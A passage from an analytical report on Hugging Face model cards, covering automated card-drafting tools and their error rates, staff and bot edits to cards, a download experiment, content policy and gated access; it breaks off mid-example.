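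Retrieval is meant to stop the language model from answering from memory. In *Unlocking Model Insights*, Singh, Lodwal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, without a retrieval step, twenty standard questions about published models. An expert who checked the answers for five of the models rated 25% completely correct, 43% partially correct and 32% incorrect. ChatGPT often gave the training hardware as three V100 chips, regardless of the model.

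*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CardGen, a system that answers 31 questions based on Hugging Face's guidelines. CardGen splits each question into smaller ones, then uses a language model to pick the sections of the paper and README that look relevant from their headings. The language model also guesses an answer, and CardGen searches those sections for passages that resemble the guess. This often works better than searching with the question, because the guess is worded more like the text that contains the answer.

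For their benchmark, CardBench, Liu and colleagues collected 4,829 model cards along with the papers and READMEs they refer to. They tested CardGen on 294 models whose cards Hugging Face's staff had rewritten. For 50 of these, human raters compared the existing card with drafts by seven language models. Liu and colleagues present the results as scores, but the eight averages on every measure add up to 36, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8. The scores are therefore almost certainly average ranks, with 8 as the best.

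| | Existing card | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 |

The best drafts were much more complete than the cards from Hugging Face's staff and almost as accurate. But a card's rank doesn't measure how many mistakes it contains, so even the top-ranked card could have had several.

### Accuracy on risks and on technical details

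Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 score how well the retrieved passages supported each answer. When GPT-4 drafted the answers too, its summaries of test results scored 86.4 out of 100, while its answers on bias, risks and limitations scored 64.2. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5, which scored 83.0 and 55.2. The answers on risks were just as relevant to the question as the others, so readers would see a fluent paragraph on the right subject either way and could not tell that the one on risks had less evidence behind it.

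Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested two more recent systems in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. MCTidy rearranges an existing card under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, plus a few others, while MCGenie writes a new card from the model's files. The test used 48 cards that were much better than most. They came from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, and each was in English, had at least 1,000 words, described a base model and came from a different organisation.

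To test MCTidy, Toma and colleagues split each original card into a checklist of facts, with a median of 69 per card, and looked for each fact by hand in the new version. The median card kept 93.8% of its facts, and the worst kept 47.9%.

Although MCTidy's instructions were to move text without adding any, 147 of 1,440 sections (10.2%) contained invented or misinterpreted content. These errors appeared in the ethical considerations section of 15 of the 48 cards, compared with two cards for training details and one for out-of-scope uses. In ten cards, MCTidy pasted in the template's description of what the ethics section should contain. On the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that the original did not make.

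Toma and colleagues regard such additions as vague, low-risk and easy to correct. That is fair for the pasted descriptions, but an invented claim about safety practices is more serious because readers who find it on the developer's own page have no reason to doubt it and may do less testing of their own.

For MCGenie, Toma and colleagues removed the existing cards and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining text files, along with the paper if there was one. The model had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the sources were inadequate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each section was correct, and GPT-5 settled disagreements.

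The judges found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 had an average of 1.41 incorrect sections, or about 31 in total, which is roughly 2% of all sections. This result looks better than it is because one of the judges was the model that wrote the drafts, the researchers did not check the judges' verdicts by hand, and a section that MCGenie left blank could hardly count as wrong.

About 60% of the errors were misstatements of the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were inferences that the source did not support. Sometimes the sources disagreed. The paper for the speech-recognition model Whisper describes audio input with 80 channels, but the configuration file for the version that Toma and colleagues tested specifies 128. A system that read only the paper would give the wrong figure for that version, even if it cited the paper correctly.

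### What the drafts leave out

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark, with 2,541 entries that each link a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset. Language models also wrote the reference cards used to score new drafts. One model picked out relevant passages, three small models drafted each field, and a larger one checked the drafts against the sources and merged them. Zhang and colleagues did this with two different editing models and averaged the results.

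Two doctoral students rated 100 of the edited cards. One gave them an average of about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for unedited drafts, and the other gave them about 3.7, compared with 3.0. The editing clearly helped, but the students' ratings were only moderately correlated (0.44), so small differences between systems on this benchmark mean little.

Zhang and colleagues then gave ten language models only the papers and compared their drafts with the reference cards. The best, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.50 out of 5 on model cards for faithfulness to the sources. It filled 78.6% of the fields that were filled in the reference cards. GPT-5-Mini was nearly as faithful, at 4.32, but filled only 21.6%. Qwen may have had an advantage because it had also selected the passages for the reference cards.

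In Zhang and colleagues' results, the most faithful model was also the most complete, so they don't really show the fundamental trade-off between faithfulness and completeness that the paper claims. GPT-5-Mini's result shows that a draft can be accurate and still leave most of the card blank, which does little harm if readers can see the gaps.

On average across all ten models, the drafts filled more than 70% of the fields on model details and performance but fewer than half of those on ethical considerations. The three small models that drafted the reference cards agreed especially closely on ethics. Zhang and colleagues found that this was mostly because the sources contained nothing on the subject and the models all produced similar filler. Having several models check each other is therefore least useful for the sections with the least evidence.

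MCGenie's blank sections show more precisely what is missing. The last column below covers the 26 models that had a paper, after Toma and colleagues took the paper away:

| Section | Blank in the original card | Blank in MCGenie's draft | Blank without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope uses | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% | 31% | 69% |
| Caveats | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| Recommendations | 6% | 23% | 77% |
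| Training datasets | 6% | 35% | 65% |
| Preparation of training data | 42% | 15% | 15% |
| Type of model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MCGenie also omitted information unrelated to safety, and often could not identify the training datasets. But it left the caveats blank about four times as often as the developers had. Developers probably learn many of these caveats by using the model and write them down only in the card. A drafting system cannot recover a caveat that developers haven't written down anywhere.

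Without the paper, most of the safety sections disappeared from the drafts. Rao and colleagues point out that many models on Hugging Face have no paper. These models most need a card, but their drafts are likely to be the emptiest.

### Why similarity to human cards is a weak target

MCGenie's drafts had an average similarity of 0.9 to the original cards, where 1 would mean practically identical in meaning. However, this measure is insensitive to the loss of safety information. When Toma and colleagues removed the papers, the median draft still scored 0.91 against the fuller version, even though most of its safety sections were now blank. Some of the highest-scoring sections were empty or nearly empty in both versions.

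Counting the wording a draft shares with a reference card is also a poor way to judge its quality. In the MetaGAI tests, Mistral-Small-24B had the highest overlap with the reference cards for datasets because it copied sentences from the papers, but its drafts were among the worst in quality.

The human cards are also a poor standard for risks. Only 14% of the hub's cards have a risk section, so a system that imitated the typical card perfectly would leave the risks out. A draft that includes a real risk the developer missed is less similar to the developer's card, so it scores worse. A more useful evaluation would check each statement against its source and separately count the template questions that the draft leaves unanswered.

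### How RiskRAG borrows risks from similar models

RiskRAG, the tool that Rao and colleagues built, can suggest risks even if the developer has published nothing about them. It draws on the 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections and on 649 cases from the AI Incident Database. Given a description of the film-review classifier from earlier, it would work like this:

1. It searches for the ten cards and ten incidents whose descriptions are most similar. The cards would probably include those of other classifiers that judge whether a text is favourable.
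2. GPT-4o extracts risks from them and rewrites each as a short phrase that starts with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". It drops risks that don't apply and adapts others. For a model trained on Chinese text, for example, a warning about cultures that don't use English becomes one about cultures that don't use Chinese.
3. It sorts the risks by type of harm, and by whether they arise from the model's abilities, from people's interaction with it, or from its effects on society.
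4. A second tool, ExploreGen, proposes realistic uses for the model. RiskRAG keeps the four likeliest and matches each risk to the uses it affects.
5. It takes mitigations from the similar cards and attaches them to the risks they address.
6. It ranks a risk higher if it affects more of the four uses, or if it comes from a real incident.

Rao and colleagues present the ranking as a simple first attempt. It is crude, because a risk that affects only one of the four uses may be the most dangerous if that use is screening patients. Incidents are a useful addition because they include harms that developers seldom mention, but many incident reports don't name the model involved. In those cases, RiskRAG links the incident to models that do the same kind of task, so a model's report can include a warning based on an incident that involved a different model.

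Rao and colleagues tested the system by having it predict the risks listed on 215 popular model cards from the models' descriptions alone. It predicted about 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only about 20% of its predictions matched anything on the model's card.

The 20% is hard to interpret because the developers' lists were incomplete. Rao and colleagues reviewed the results for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the extra risks to be relevant. For Google's flan-t5-large, these included hallucination, misinformation and poor support for some languages. They may well be right, but they were judging their own system, and a relevant risk is only one that the model could plausibly have. Some suggestions were wrong. For example, RiskRAG listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that takes images as input but produces only text.

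### The two user studies

In the first study, 50 AI developers compared RiskRAG's reports with the risk sections of ordinary model cards. Each developer read one of each, for two different text models, and considered using the models for a hiring chatbot. After reading the first, they wrote an email asking their manager to approve the model.

Of the 50, 74% preferred RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks and 4.08 for giving clear ways to reduce them, compared with 3.40 and 3.08 for the ordinary cards. RiskRAG also scored higher for relevance to the hiring task and ease of understanding, but these differences were not statistically significant. The relevance result is a little disappointing, because RiskRAG is supposed to match risks to particular uses. However, Rao and colleagues had picked ordinary cards with fairly detailed risk sections,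 so this was a harder test than a comparison with typical cards.

The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each chose between two models for describing photographs on web pages, and between two others for subtitling broadcasts. They made a first choice from short descriptions, then read about a related incident and either the ordinary risk sections or RiskRAG's reports. They could then change their choice, and had to explain their final one.

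Three of the researchers counted the risks and mitigations in each explanation and rated how well it weighed the model's benefits against its risks. With RiskRAG, developers did significantly better on all three measures. Designers did better on risks and overall quality, while the improvement for media professionals was not statistically significant. Most people in each group preferred RiskRAG, from 58% of developers to 70% of media professionals.

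Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading about the risks. Rao and colleagues report that confidence fell further with RiskRAG and link this to more cautious decisions. But the extra drop was not statistically significant in any group, so it could easily be due to chance.

The study has two larger problems as evidence of better decisions. RiskRAG gives readers a structured list of risks and mitigations, and two of the three measures count how many of these they then mention. Rao and colleagues also deliberately paired models of similar quality, so there was no correct choice. The study shows that people argue for their choice more thoroughly when they have a fuller report, but it does not test whether they choose safer models or would notice a false risk on the list.

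### Tests that nobody ran

All of these systems restate what somebody has written or infer what is probably true, and neither can replace a safety test. RiskRAG might warn that the film-review classifier does badly on reviews in dialect, because similar models do, but it can't determine whether this model has the problem or how severe it is. A drafting system could summarise Google's safety tests of MedGemma accurately, but it would find no such results for the derived model that extracts information from prescriptions.

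The language models in these studies are all older than the best ones available now. More capable models will probably misquote papers less often, but the cards they draft will still lack any measurement that nobody has made.

However, a language model can help run the test. In late 2025, Hugging Face (2025) began promoting a library of "skills", instructions that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can follow. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills*, a page about the plugin for Claude, suggests the request "Run evaluations on my model and update the model card". An agent that does this adds new evidence instead of rephrasing old text. But the owner still has to choose a safety test, and the hub's list of official benchmarks had no safety category in March 2026.

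### How to mark inferred text

A draft should show which statements come from the developer, which are inferences, and which come from tests. For the film-review classifier, it might look like this (the content is invented):

> The developer states in the model's metadata that the training data are English film reviews from IMDb. The model may mistake sarcasm for praise, but this is inferred from three similar classifiers and has not been tested on this model. In testing, it misclassified 41 of 200 reviews written in Scots (results linked). No information was found about its performance on reviews written by children.

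Some of the systems already record most of what this would need. The models that drafted cards for MetaGAI had to give a supporting quotation, a source and a confidence level for each answer. The quotation is the most useful because a reader can check it, whereas the confidence level is only the drafting model's rating of its own work. MCGenie's citations were sometimes wrong, but a reader can at least find the mistake by opening the cited file.

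These labels have to be in the visible text, not in a hidden comment like the Trainer's advice to proofread. Developers should also keep the word "inferred" until somebody has tested the claim. Otherwise a guess based on other models will look like the developer's own finding, which is the same problem default risk text creates.

### Drafting on the hub, and who approves it

Hugging Face does not appear to have built this kind of drafting into its website. According to its *Hub documentation*, developers can click a button to import a model card template, but this fills the card with placeholders. Rao and colleagues suggest that hubs could integrate RiskRAG into card creation. For now, owners who want a draft have to use a separate tool or an agent.

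In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Hugging Face employee whose job included proposing missing cards described automating that work with agents. The proposals don't necessarily cover safety. For instance, in *Add model card, pipeline tag, and links to code & paper*, nielsr offered one owner a new card with metadata, a description, links and usage examples, but listed nothing on risks or limitations.

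The model's owner decides whether to publish the card, whoever drafts it. The plugin for Claude uses an access token from the owner's Hugging Face account. If that token allows changes to the repository, an agent could presumably update the card before the owner reads the new text.

Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as preliminary drafts that need human oversight, and Rao and colleagues say that RiskRAG should assist developers, not replace them. Human review works well for technical details, because an owner can check a learning rate against a file in seconds. It works less well for risks, because an owner who has never tested the model can't tell which of the suggested risks are real. These owners are probably also the most likely to want a draft.

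## Edits by platform staff, bots and other users

Owners have the final say over most model cards, but they don't write all of the text. Hugging Face's staff have written whole cards for models that other organisations made. Staff and automated accounts also propose small edits, and users report problems in discussion threads. It is not always easy for a reader to find out who wrote what:

| Practice | Who approves the change | Where the writer's name appears |
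|---|---|---|
| Staff write a whole card | The owner, or staff themselves if they run the repository | Sometimes in a notice on the card |
| Staff or a bot propose a small edit | The owner | In the pull request and the edit history |
| A user reports a problem | Nobody approves the report, but only people with write access can change the card | In the discussion thread |

### Whole cards by Hugging Face's staff

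BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and developers still build on it. Hugging Face staff explain near the top of *BERT base model (cased)*, the card for one version, that the team behind BERT did not write a card and that "this model card has been written by the Hugging Face team". The model had about 3.2 million downloads in one month of 2026, so many people depend on safety information from writers who did not build it.

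The section on bias is better than most, because staff ran a test. They gave BERT the sentence "The man worked as a", followed by a blank, and listed the five most likely words: lawyer, waiter, cop, detective and doctor. For a woman, the words were nurse, waitress, maid, housekeeper and cook. BERT gave "nurse" a probability of about 17%, while no occupation for the man reached 5%. Staff did not need Google's training records to run the test, and the card includes the code so that anyone can repeat it.

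Elsewhere, staff had to infer or generalise. They wrote that the model is "mostly intended to be fine-tuned", which is probably right, but only Google can say with authority what it intended. They warned that the bias "will also affect all fine-tuned versions of this model". This is sensible, but nobody can have tested every version, and a developer might fine-tune a model specifically to reduce its bias.

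Who approves a staff-written card depends on who runs the repository. According to Hugging Face's *BERT community*, Hugging Face's transformers team maintains the "google-bert" account, although the name suggests it belongs to Google. Staff therefore approve changes to a BERT card that staff wrote. They also accept outside edits, such as the typo correction mixx (2022) made to another BERT card in *Update README.md*, which a Hugging Face employee merged two days later.

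Edits to someone else's repository need the owner's approval. In *Update Model Card*, Marissa proposed a new card for one popular model. A commenter liked it but was unsure who had permission to merge it, so they asked the developer, boris, who merged it with thanks. Not every reviewer looked closely. On one proposal from Hugging Face's effort to standardise cards, sgugger wrote that something was better than nothing, merged the text, and left any comments for a later proposal. That rule is fair for usage instructions, but a standard warning that nobody has checked can mislead readers more than a blank section.

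The notice about who wrote a card can also be deleted. The card for flan-t5-xl, another of Google's language models, used to end with the sentence "This model card was written by the team at Hugging Face." ArthurZ, a staff member, deleted that sentence, its heading and its entry in the table of contents in a commit titled *Update README.md*, which changed nothing else. ArthurZ gave no reason in the commit, though there may have been a good one, such as Google taking over the card. Readers now have to search the edit history to learn that Google did not originally write the text.

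When people copy a model card, they may also copy its credits. A user's copy of Hugging Face's *BERT base model (uncased)* still has the notice crediting Hugging Face's team. The notice is accurate about the original text, but the user can edit everything beneath it, and readers may assume that Hugging Face endorses the edited version.

### An experiment with 42 cards

The best evidence on what staff-written cards achieve comes from an experiment that Liang and colleagues ran in late 2022, shortly before Hugging Face released its guidebook and generated cards for the 200 most downloaded models. It worked as follows:

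1. They looked for models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words.
2. A Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, who was also one of the paper's authors, wrote detailed cards for 42 of these models. Each took about 40 minutes, and the average length was 597 words.
3. They uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November and the other 16 a week later.
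4. As controls, they randomly selected 92 models that met the same criteria, and did not add cards to them.
5. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each upload.

They divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average from before the upload, so that a few hugely popular models would not swamp the rest. They then used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

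Y = β₀ + β₁ × (treated) + β₂ × (after) + β₃ × (treated × after)

Y is a model's adjusted weekly downloads. "Treated" is 1 for models that got a new card and 0 for controls, and "after" is 1 for the weeks after the upload and 0 for the weeks before. The coefficients mean the following:

- β₀ is the controls' average before the upload, which is 1 because of the adjustment.
- β₁ is the difference between the groups before the upload, which the adjustment makes 0.
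- β₂ is the change among the controls, which reflects anything that affected all the models, such as a holiday.
- β₃ is the additional change among models with new cards, and is therefore the estimated effect of the cards.

The total change for models with new cards is β₂ + β₃. The results were very different for the two batches (the ranges are 95% confidence intervals):

| | Models with new cards | Controls |
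|---|---|---|
| First batch (26 models) | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second batch (16 models) | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change (p = 0.30) |

In the first batch, the estimated effect was practically nil:

β₃ ≈ 0.022 − 0.024 = −0.002

In the second, β₃ was positive and statistically significant (p = 0.01), but Liang and colleagues do not report its size. The 29.0% is the total change for the treated models, so it does not isolate the effect of the cards.

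Liang and colleagues describe this as a moderate increase in downloads but don't give a combined estimate, which would depend heavily on the method. Weighting the treated models' changes by the number of models in each batch gives an average of about 12%, while giving more weight to the more precise result gives about 3%. Neither figure subtracts the change among the control models.

They suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, since people download fewer models over the holiday. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads. A holiday drop would also have affected the controls, so β₂ should correct for it, and the controls' downloads rose slightly in the first batch. More likely, 16 models are too small a sample, and a couple that happened to become popular could account for much of the second result.

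The method also assumes that, without new cards, downloads of the treated models would have changed by the same percentage as those of the controls. Random assignment would have justified this assumption. Liang and colleagues chose the controls at random from similar models, but do not say that they randomly assigned models to the two groups. If the employee tended to pick models that were attracting attention, downloads of those models might have risen faster even without new cards.

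When the paper appeared in a journal as *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the experiment's results moved to the supplementary figures, and the abstract no longer mentioned the experiment or its effect on downloads. The journal version also declares as a competing interest that two authors worked for Hugging Face. In the earlier version, those two listed the company as their affiliation, but the authors declared no conflict of interest.

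A later analysis by Schölzel is also inconclusive. The notice that Hugging Face's staff wrote the card was associated with 8 to 26 extra likes, depending on the other features in the regression, but no estimate was statistically significant. One estimate was 13 likes with a standard error of about 22, which is compatible with a large benefit or none at all.

Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence of improved safety. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the new cards were accurate, whether users read the limitations, or whether anyone used the models more safely as a result. A good warning should stop some people from downloading a model that is wrong for their purpose, so a successful safety section could reduce downloads. The experiment also cannot show which part of a card mattered.

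### The cost of writing the missing cards

The 40 minutes per card is useful for estimating costs. Applying Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' figures for September 2026, the number of models without a card is

3,030,698 × (1 − 0.664) ≈ 1.02 million

and writing cards for all of them would take

1.02 million × 40 minutes ≈ 679,000 hours

or about 340 person-years of 2,000 hours each. If a person-year cost $150,000 (an assumption), the total would be about $51 million, or 0.4% of what NVIDIA has agreed to pay for Hugging Face. The company could probably find that much money, but it would be a poor way to spend it, because most of these models have few users and some are only stored experiments.

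It would make more sense to start with models that people use. Erfan and colleagues counted 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Writing new cards for all of them would take about 65,000 hours, or 33 person-years. Many already have adequate cards, so the real figure would be lower.

Both estimates are for summarising what is already known about a model. The employee in the experiment worked on fairly popular models, which are more likely to have a paper or other sources to draw on. Finding out how an obscure model fails would require testing it, which could take several hours.

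### Librarian Bot and the base model sprint

Hugging Face has put much of its editing effort into metadata. It employs a "Machine Learning Librarian", who set up an organisation on the hub called Librarian Bots. Hugging Face says the organisation's purpose is to use machine learning to improve metadata and documentation, with the "ultimate goal" of making things easier to find.

The best-known of these tools proposes missing base models. In *Librarian Bot*, for example, librarian-bot read a configuration file that merging software had created to list the models combined in a merged model. It then added their names to the `base_model` field in a pull request for the owner to review. The stated reasons were that the change would make the model easier to discover and show which models had influenced others.

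The profile of Hugging Face's *Librarian Bot* identifies it as a bot and names the employee who runs it. When an owner merges one of its proposals, the edit history lists Librarian Bot as a co-author. The card itself does not mention the bot, but this hardly matters for a base model's name, which readers can check.

Some base models are harder to identify, so Hugging Face also asked volunteers to help. Its *Base Model Metadata Sprint* offered prizes for strong contributions and provided a spreadsheet of models that had a card but no listed base model. Volunteers were to start with models that had many likes, check that nobody had already proposed a change, and read the card and files for clues. If they found that a model was derived from Zephyr, for example, they would open a pull request that added Zephyr to the metadata and explained their reasoning, then record the result in the spreadsheet.

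Volunteers who were unsure could ask the model's owner, and Hugging Face told them to write "Not Required" rather than add a wrong answer. It also told them to write "Not Required" for models that had no base model. The spreadsheet therefore has the same entry for a model trained from scratch and one whose origin nobody could work out, although the difference matters to anyone looking for inherited faults.

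Neither project asks for text about limitations, but a base model link has some safety value. Readers of a nearly empty card can follow it to the original developer's warnings, as with the fine-tunes of MedGemma, and researchers can use it to trace which models might share a fault.

Owners seem to welcome these edits, judging by a few examples. An owner accepted the base model that davanstrien proposed in *Add base_model metadata*. The owner who merged Aarsen's similar proposal, *Add `base_model` to let HF make a link between the models*, called it a "pretty cool feature". Another owner closed julien-c's proposal, *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, because it conflicted with another edit, but said they would make the change by hand and planned to include the field in future. A count of merged pull requests would miss cases like this, where the owner adopts the suggestion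 without merging it.

### Twenty recent staff proposals

Hugging Face's community team also proposes edits, by hand or with some automation. Much of this work is done by a staff member, Niels (nielsr). Twenty of these pull requests, including some from 2025 and 2026, show some of the changes the team asks owners to make. They came from a search, so they are not a random sample.

| What the proposal added or corrected | Number of the 20 proposals |
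|---|---|
| Task | 17 |
| Links to a paper or code | 15 |
| Library | 13 |
| Instructions for using the model | 3 |
| Licence | 2 |
| Safety text | 1 |

Most proposals made several changes, so the numbers add up to more than 20. nielsr's *Add pipeline_tag and library_name to metadata* is typical, and added only the task and library. nielsr's *Link model card to Hugging Face paper page and add sample usage* gave the owner a link and some code copied from the project's own documentation.

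Only one of the 20 proposals, nielsr's *Add pipeline tag, library name, and GitHub link to model card*, mentioned safety. In the description, nielsr wrote "updated the safety policy section" without explaining what changed or why. The title does not mention safety, so an owner in a hurry could merge the proposal without noticing the safety edit. If the sample were random, one in 20 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 25%, but safety text is fairly clearly not the main purpose of these proposals.

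In some proposals, nielsr deliberately left the text alone. In *Add pipeline_tag and library_name metadata*, nielsr assured the owner that all the original descriptions and use cases were unchanged. *Fix placeholders and add citation* replaced placeholders in the card, but its description mentions only links and a citation. In *Add pipeline tag and link to paper*, nielsr added a task and a paper link to another card, then wrote "Everything else looks great!" This was presumably encouragement, but an owner could take it to mean that the card needed no further information about risks.

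Owners had merged four of the 20 proposals, 13 were still open, and three had no visible status. Owners had therefore merged about 24% of those with a known status. The share they eventually accept is probably higher, since some of the open proposals may have been only a few days old. All four merged proposals concerned metadata, links or usage instructions, so they provide no evidence about whether owners would accept a stranger's account of their model's risks.

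The emphasis on discovery is a change from what Hugging Face first had in mind for pull requests. When the feature launched in May 2022, Hugging Face's *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* (2022) listed several possible uses, the first of which was to suggest better disclosure of ethical biases in model cards. The change is understandable, because a staff member can identify a model's task from its files in a minute but can't determine its limitations that way. With almost no extra effort, staff could still ask about limitations in the proposals they already send, for example by writing, "This card has no limitations section. Is there anything people should avoid using the model for?"

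### Problems that users report

Users often find faults that a developer missed, and they can report them in the discussion tab. Only people who open that tab will see the warning until somebody with write access reads the report and edits the card.

Most models have no discussion threads. *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, by Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, found 23,188 threads on 9,211 of 480,691 models (1.9%) in January 2024, excluding 93,463 pull requests. After removing threads that were very short, not in English, or on models with no likes or downloads, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to identify 11,278 threads that contained a question.

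About 69% of these questions got a response, and the median question got one on the same day. A question that went unanswered for 24 hours was unlikely ever to get an answer. Threads in which the model's owner or their team took part typically had two responses, while other threads typically had none. Toma and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the questions needed specialised knowledge of the model. They state in the abstract that 40.1% of questions remained open without a response, but this is a percentage of open threads only. Such questions made up 28.8% of all questions.

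Toma and colleagues also compared users' questions with the sections of a standard model card, and judged that a developer who followed the template could have answered 42.5% of them in advance. This is a good argument for more complete cards, but not especially for safety sections, because users mostly asked about technical details and troubleshooting. Toma and colleagues therefore recommend adding more information on the architecture, data preparation and training code, and new sections on usage and hardware requirements.

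A more recent study, *When Models Meet Users*, directly counts threads about safety. It examines 662 threads about 38 models with unusually active communities, each with at least 50 threads. It labels 137 of the threads as about access and licensing, 72 as about documentation and tutorials, and only four (0.6%) as about bias or content moderation.

Actual interest in safety is probably somewhat higher. The researchers excluded models whose discussions were mostly political or non-technical, and some of those threads may well have been complaints about bias. They also classified 53 threads as being about output quality, a category that includes invented answers. A developer could turn many of those complaints into a useful limitations section, even though the users were not thinking about documentation.

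Both studies excluded pull requests, so it remains unclear how often users propose safety text. Users who do also depend on the owner's cooperation. According to Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions*, owners can turn off pull requests and discussions for a repository. Anyone with write access can lock a thread, edit other people's comments (which adds a link to the edit history), or hide a comment. Hiding is permanent, and nobody can read a hidden comment.

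These powers are useful against spam and abuse, and there is no evidence that owners often misuse them. But they let the person with the most to lose from a public warning control it. The warning may also not reach people who already have the model. The hub stores proposed edits separately from the main files, so people who copy the repository do not get them by default.

### Whether outsiders should write safety text

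BERT's developers did not write a card for the hub. If Hugging Face's staff had not written one, the model's users might have had no warning there about bias. Many other developers have presumably moved on from models that people still use, and those models will often have no card unless an outsider writes it. Outsiders can also make cards more consistent. In the journal version of their study, Liang and colleagues found that only 20% of the 100 most popular cards had all the recommended sections. A small team that edits many cards can give them the same outline, which makes models easier to compare.

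There is a little evidence that staff-written cards are accurate, since Liu and colleagues' raters ranked them slightly above the best language model's drafts for accuracy. Staff seem to have made only claims they could support when describing other people's models.

Outsiders don't know how the model was made, so of the three roles in Hugging Face's template, they can fill only the sociotechnic's reasonably well. Unless the information is public, they cannot know which data the developer removed, which safety tests the model failed before release, or which uses the developer considered and rejected.

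Outside edits also make it less clear who is responsible for a card. If staff write a section and someone later finds a serious fault in it, the developer and staff may each expect the other to correct it. Few cards change much once they are finished, so this confusion could leave an error in place for years. A missing authorship notice makes this worse for readers, who will assume the developer vouches for every sentence.

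Staff may also have interests of their own. Hugging Face benefits when people use the models on its site. If its sale to NVIDIA goes through, Hugging Face staff will be proposing edits to the cards of models that compete with NVIDIA's. Adding a task name is fairly harmless, but a competitor might reasonably object if NVIDIA employees described its model's risks.

Most of these problems are manageable if each statement comes from someone with the knowledge to make it. Developers should describe the training and intended uses, while outsiders can report tests they have run, giving their names, the date and the code. The BERT card's list of occupations would meet this standard if it had a date, but its statement about every fine-tuned version would not.

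Hugging Face already displays benchmark scores from outsiders before the model's owner has approved them, and it could do the same with signed safety findings. A false or malicious warning could harm a small developer, so the owner would need a way to reply beside it. This would be better for readers than the current system, which lets an owner leave the finding in an unmerged pull request.

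## Content rules, access conditions and removals

Hugging Face leaves the wording of a model card mostly to the model's owner, but it decides whether the card and the model stay online. Its staff can also put a warning in front of a card, lower a model's visibility or block downloads. Owners can use gated access to require people to accept terms before downloading a model.

### The content policy

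The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on a site that archives companies' terms, records no change to it between May and October 2026. According to the extracts in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, it restricts:

- content that harms, harasses or demeans people, or promotes discrimination;
- sexual content made without explicit consent or used for harassment, and any that involves minors;
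- terrorist content, and content that glorifies violence or suffering;
- other people's private information, and content that infringes intellectual property.

Poor or missing documentation is not one of these categories. One clause requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels a clause of this kind as being for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. The quoted wording does not require uploaders to describe those steps on the model card, although people who build on the model would need to know them.

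When staff find a problem, they can do any of the following, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*:

- ask the owner to change the content;
- "unrank" it, which presumably makes it harder to find;
- add a not-for-all-audiences tag;
- restrict interactions;
- disable access to the content or remove it;
- suspend or close the account.

Only the first of these is likely to improve a card. The clause does not specify which changes staff may ask for, so they could ask for a warning or a better limitations section. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* explains that staff can also act on content outside the listed categories if developments in AI create new risks.

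Users can report a repository for an ethical issue, a legal issue, a fault or some other reason. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. A complaint is therefore visible in the discussion tab even if staff do nothing.

### How the rules changed

Gorwa and Veale, who study how online platforms and technology are governed, traced the early versions of these rules in *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023). Their term "model marketplace" means the same as "model hub" in this report.

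| Date | What changed | What it meant for documentation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | First terms of service. Content must not be "misleading or unlawful", and staff may remove anything that concerns them | A false card could break the terms |
| August 2022 | First detailed content policy. It has guidelines for comments, but only invites feedback on models | No standard for models or their cards |
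| June 2023 | One list of restrictions for all content. Staff also consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people use it | A card could count as evidence of how developers handle a model |
| April 2025 | Date of the current text | Staff may ask for changes, which could include changes to the card |

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as a core value of the June 2023 revision, meaning both users' consent to what they see on the site and the consent of people whose identity or work a model represents. The company said it preferred owners and users to settle disputes between themselves, and that staff would intervene "only when necessary". The rules for models became much more specific, but improving a model card was still left to negotiation.

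### How gated access works

Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes the procedure, which has these steps:

1. The owner turns on access requests in the model's settings. They are off by default.
2. The owner chooses between automatic approval, which is the default, and manual approval.
3. If they wish, the owner adds their own wording and questions to the request.
4. A user who wants the files agrees to share their username and email address with the owner, and answers any questions.
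5. With automatic approval, the user gets access immediately. With manual approval, the user waits for the owner's decision.

The owner can put the extra wording in the card's metadata. For the film-review classifier, it might look like this:

```yaml
extra_gated_prompt: >-
  This model often mistakes sarcasm for praise.
  Do not use it to moderate comments.
extra_gated_fields:
  What will you use the model for?: text
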